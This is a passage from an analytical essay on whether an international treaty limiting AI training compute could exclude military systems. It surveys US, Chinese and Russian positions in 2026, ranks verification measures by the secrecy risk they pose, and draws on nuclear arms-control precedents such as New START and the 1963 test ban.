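The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024, makes a similar exception. It excludes national defence from its scope. States also need not apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day.

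These exclusions are open-ended, with no ceiling and no outside check. They are weak evidence of what states would accept in an arms control treaty, because the drafters were trying to protect consumers and citizens, and defence in the EU is largely a matter for national governments. But they make an open-ended exclusion the familiar option. A defence ministry negotiating over compute could cite two recent agreements that exempted defence and ask why this one should be different.

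### Government positions in late 2026

The United States has set out its position on military AI in more detail than any other state. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes plans for more high-security computing facilities and an aim of "technological overmatch against every adversary". The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no outside party can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A month earlier, the Department of War had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

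The administration has also rejected international control of AI more generally. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation argued for "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that some bad elements of AI needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" in any form.

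Chinese leader Xi Jinping, by contrast, called at the same meetings for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He and Trump had already agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice.

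Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and it had already stopped cooperating with American nuclear inspections.

The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with Trump in September, is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't deal with armed forces. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Even if binding, it would give foreign governments no right to inspect anything.

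None of these statements contains an offer or a refusal to limit excluded compute, so anything beyond them is inference. The American memorandum would be very hard to reconcile with chips that need a foreign regulator's permission to run, but it does not obviously rule out declaring a total or letting inspectors count deliveries. The planned facilities suggest that the Pentagon would ask for far more than 3,200 H100-equivalents. Xi's call for human control is compatible with inspections but does not commit China to any. An understanding about who makes military decisions requires no limit on compute, and it may have appealed to both governments partly because neither would have to open a data centre to inspectors.

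### Where refusal would probably begin

The measures for bounding excluded compute can be ranked by how much a military would put at risk by accepting them:

| Measure | What a rival learns if it works | What the host would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared total | Approximate computing capacity | Exposing weakness |
| Chips that report only totals | Total use, or only that it stayed below a limit | A backdoor in the meter |
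| Transfer accounting | The number, model and date of deliveries | Revealing a build-up or a supplier |
| Monitoring from outside | Location, power supply and perhaps the tempo of operations | Attack, or warning of its plans |
| Information barrier | A yes-or-no answer about training | Foreign-approved equipment handling classified data |
| Escorted entry | Location, layout and the number of chips | Visitors who see or leave behind something else |

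The ranking is a judgement that a military could reasonably dispute. For example, one more worried about sabotage than spying might prefer two visits a year to a permanent meter beside every accelerator.

Some states might refuse even the mildest measure. China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, and the British Admiralty objected to revealing its stocks. An equal ceiling with a range proof would partly solve this problem.

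Transfer accounting has better prospects, at least in theory. States designing naval reactors have been willing to discuss similar reports on their fuel, though a submarine programme involves far fewer deliveries than a military cloud.

The nuclear record suggests that states can accept foreign inspectors inside sensitive sites. Under New START, Russian and American officers stood within a few metres of each other's covered warheads to count one kind of object, at bases both sides had listed in advance. The United States objected much more strongly to visits at places it had not chosen, where inspectors might find secrets unrelated to the treaty. This risk was the problem with inspections anywhere at any time, and the reason Congress wanted a presidential veto over chemical weapons inspections.

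For compute, an escorted count in a separate, declared hall is therefore more realistic than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. A visit to a computer room inside an intelligence agency's headquarters is much less realistic. States may be even less willing to accept an information barrier that processes the agency's training records. Weapons laboratories have demonstrated information barriers, but no treaty has required a military to run its working data through one.

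A neutral inspectorate would not remove these fears. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could, in principle, see everything and report only whether a state was complying, but any government considering this will remember that the United States reportedly used the UN's inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

The ranking could also change as AI improves. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better analysis helps inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same readings. Power-meter readings that reveal little today might reveal much more when a future model analyzes them. A state might therefore refuse a measure because of what the data could expose later, especially if the agreement lets inspectors keep old readings forever.

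### Equal ceilings and proportional ones

States would also disagree about the size of the exclusion. An equal ceiling gives every state the same number of excluded chips, and so the same breakout time. It favours states with less compute, because they can withhold a larger share of what they have. A proportional ceiling favours states with more compute, because it lets them withhold more chips.

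With a ceiling of 1% of national compute, the United States in Epoch AI's scenario could reach 10^26 FLOP in four days, while China would need about two months. The estimates of the two countries' compute are for different dates, so the real gap may be smaller, but China would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that allowed its rival 13 times as much secret compute. American officials would object to the same absolute ceiling for both countries, because it would cancel their lead in the part of the system that nobody could inspect.

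The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used a proportional rule, setting the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The limits held for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. New START set equal limits, which were easier to defend because the American and Russian arsenals were already about the same size.

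Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and that a race for advanced AI may offer no such basis. If one state expects a lead to become permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring, and a generous exclusion might not persuade it. Equal ceilings are still the better starting point for the United States and China, because they are simpler to check and tied directly to breakout time. The United States might accept an equal ceiling more readily if its larger civilian stock remained available for permitted work under inspection.

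### Is any exclusion tolerable?

Opponents of any exclusion argue that armed forces are the last organisations that should get one, because they have money, secrecy and a strong reason to want a more powerful model than their rivals have. A treaty that inspected universities but not intelligence agencies would monitor the people least likely to build something dangerous in secret. Also, once one state had an exclusion, others would demand the same.

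The case is stronger if a forbidden model could be decisive. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger prize for cheating requires better monitoring. If the prize is large enough, even a small chance of missing a training run would be too much. The reasoning behind the MIRI draft is similar. It has no military exception, and its limit is low enough that even 32 chips could break it within a year.

The assumption that a state could win a decisive advantage makes an exclusion intolerable, but it also makes a treaty without one harder to conclude. A state that could win that advantage by expelling the inspectors has a better alternative to the deal, and its rival has to worry about that alternative too.

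Supporters of an exclusion think no major military power would join a treaty without one. Their best precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Neither did Russia or China. More than 150 states joined anyway, and the treaty did a great deal of good, because the countries where mines most endanger civilians could join without the great powers. But a treaty limiting AI training would miss most of the compute that matters if the United States and China stayed out.

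Still, major powers have sometimes accepted inspections without a national security exclusion. The INF Treaty and New START had none for the weapons and bases they covered, although those weapons were among each side's most sensitive assets. Opponents of an exclusion can fairly say that governments tend to present their opening demands as non-negotiable. The missile talks of the 1980s made a lot of progress once negotiators had found a less revealing form of inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. The most promising way to get a treaty with no exceptions is therefore to develop checks that militaries would accept, but nobody has yet shown that such checks work on a classified data centre.

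The remaining option is to accept an exclusion now and narrow it later, as happened with nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that they could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. In 1974 they agreed to limit each underground explosion to 150 kilotons, but the limit did not formally take effect until 1990, after they had negotiated a way to measure large tests on site. Narrowing the exclusion to a limit that each side could check therefore took 27 years.
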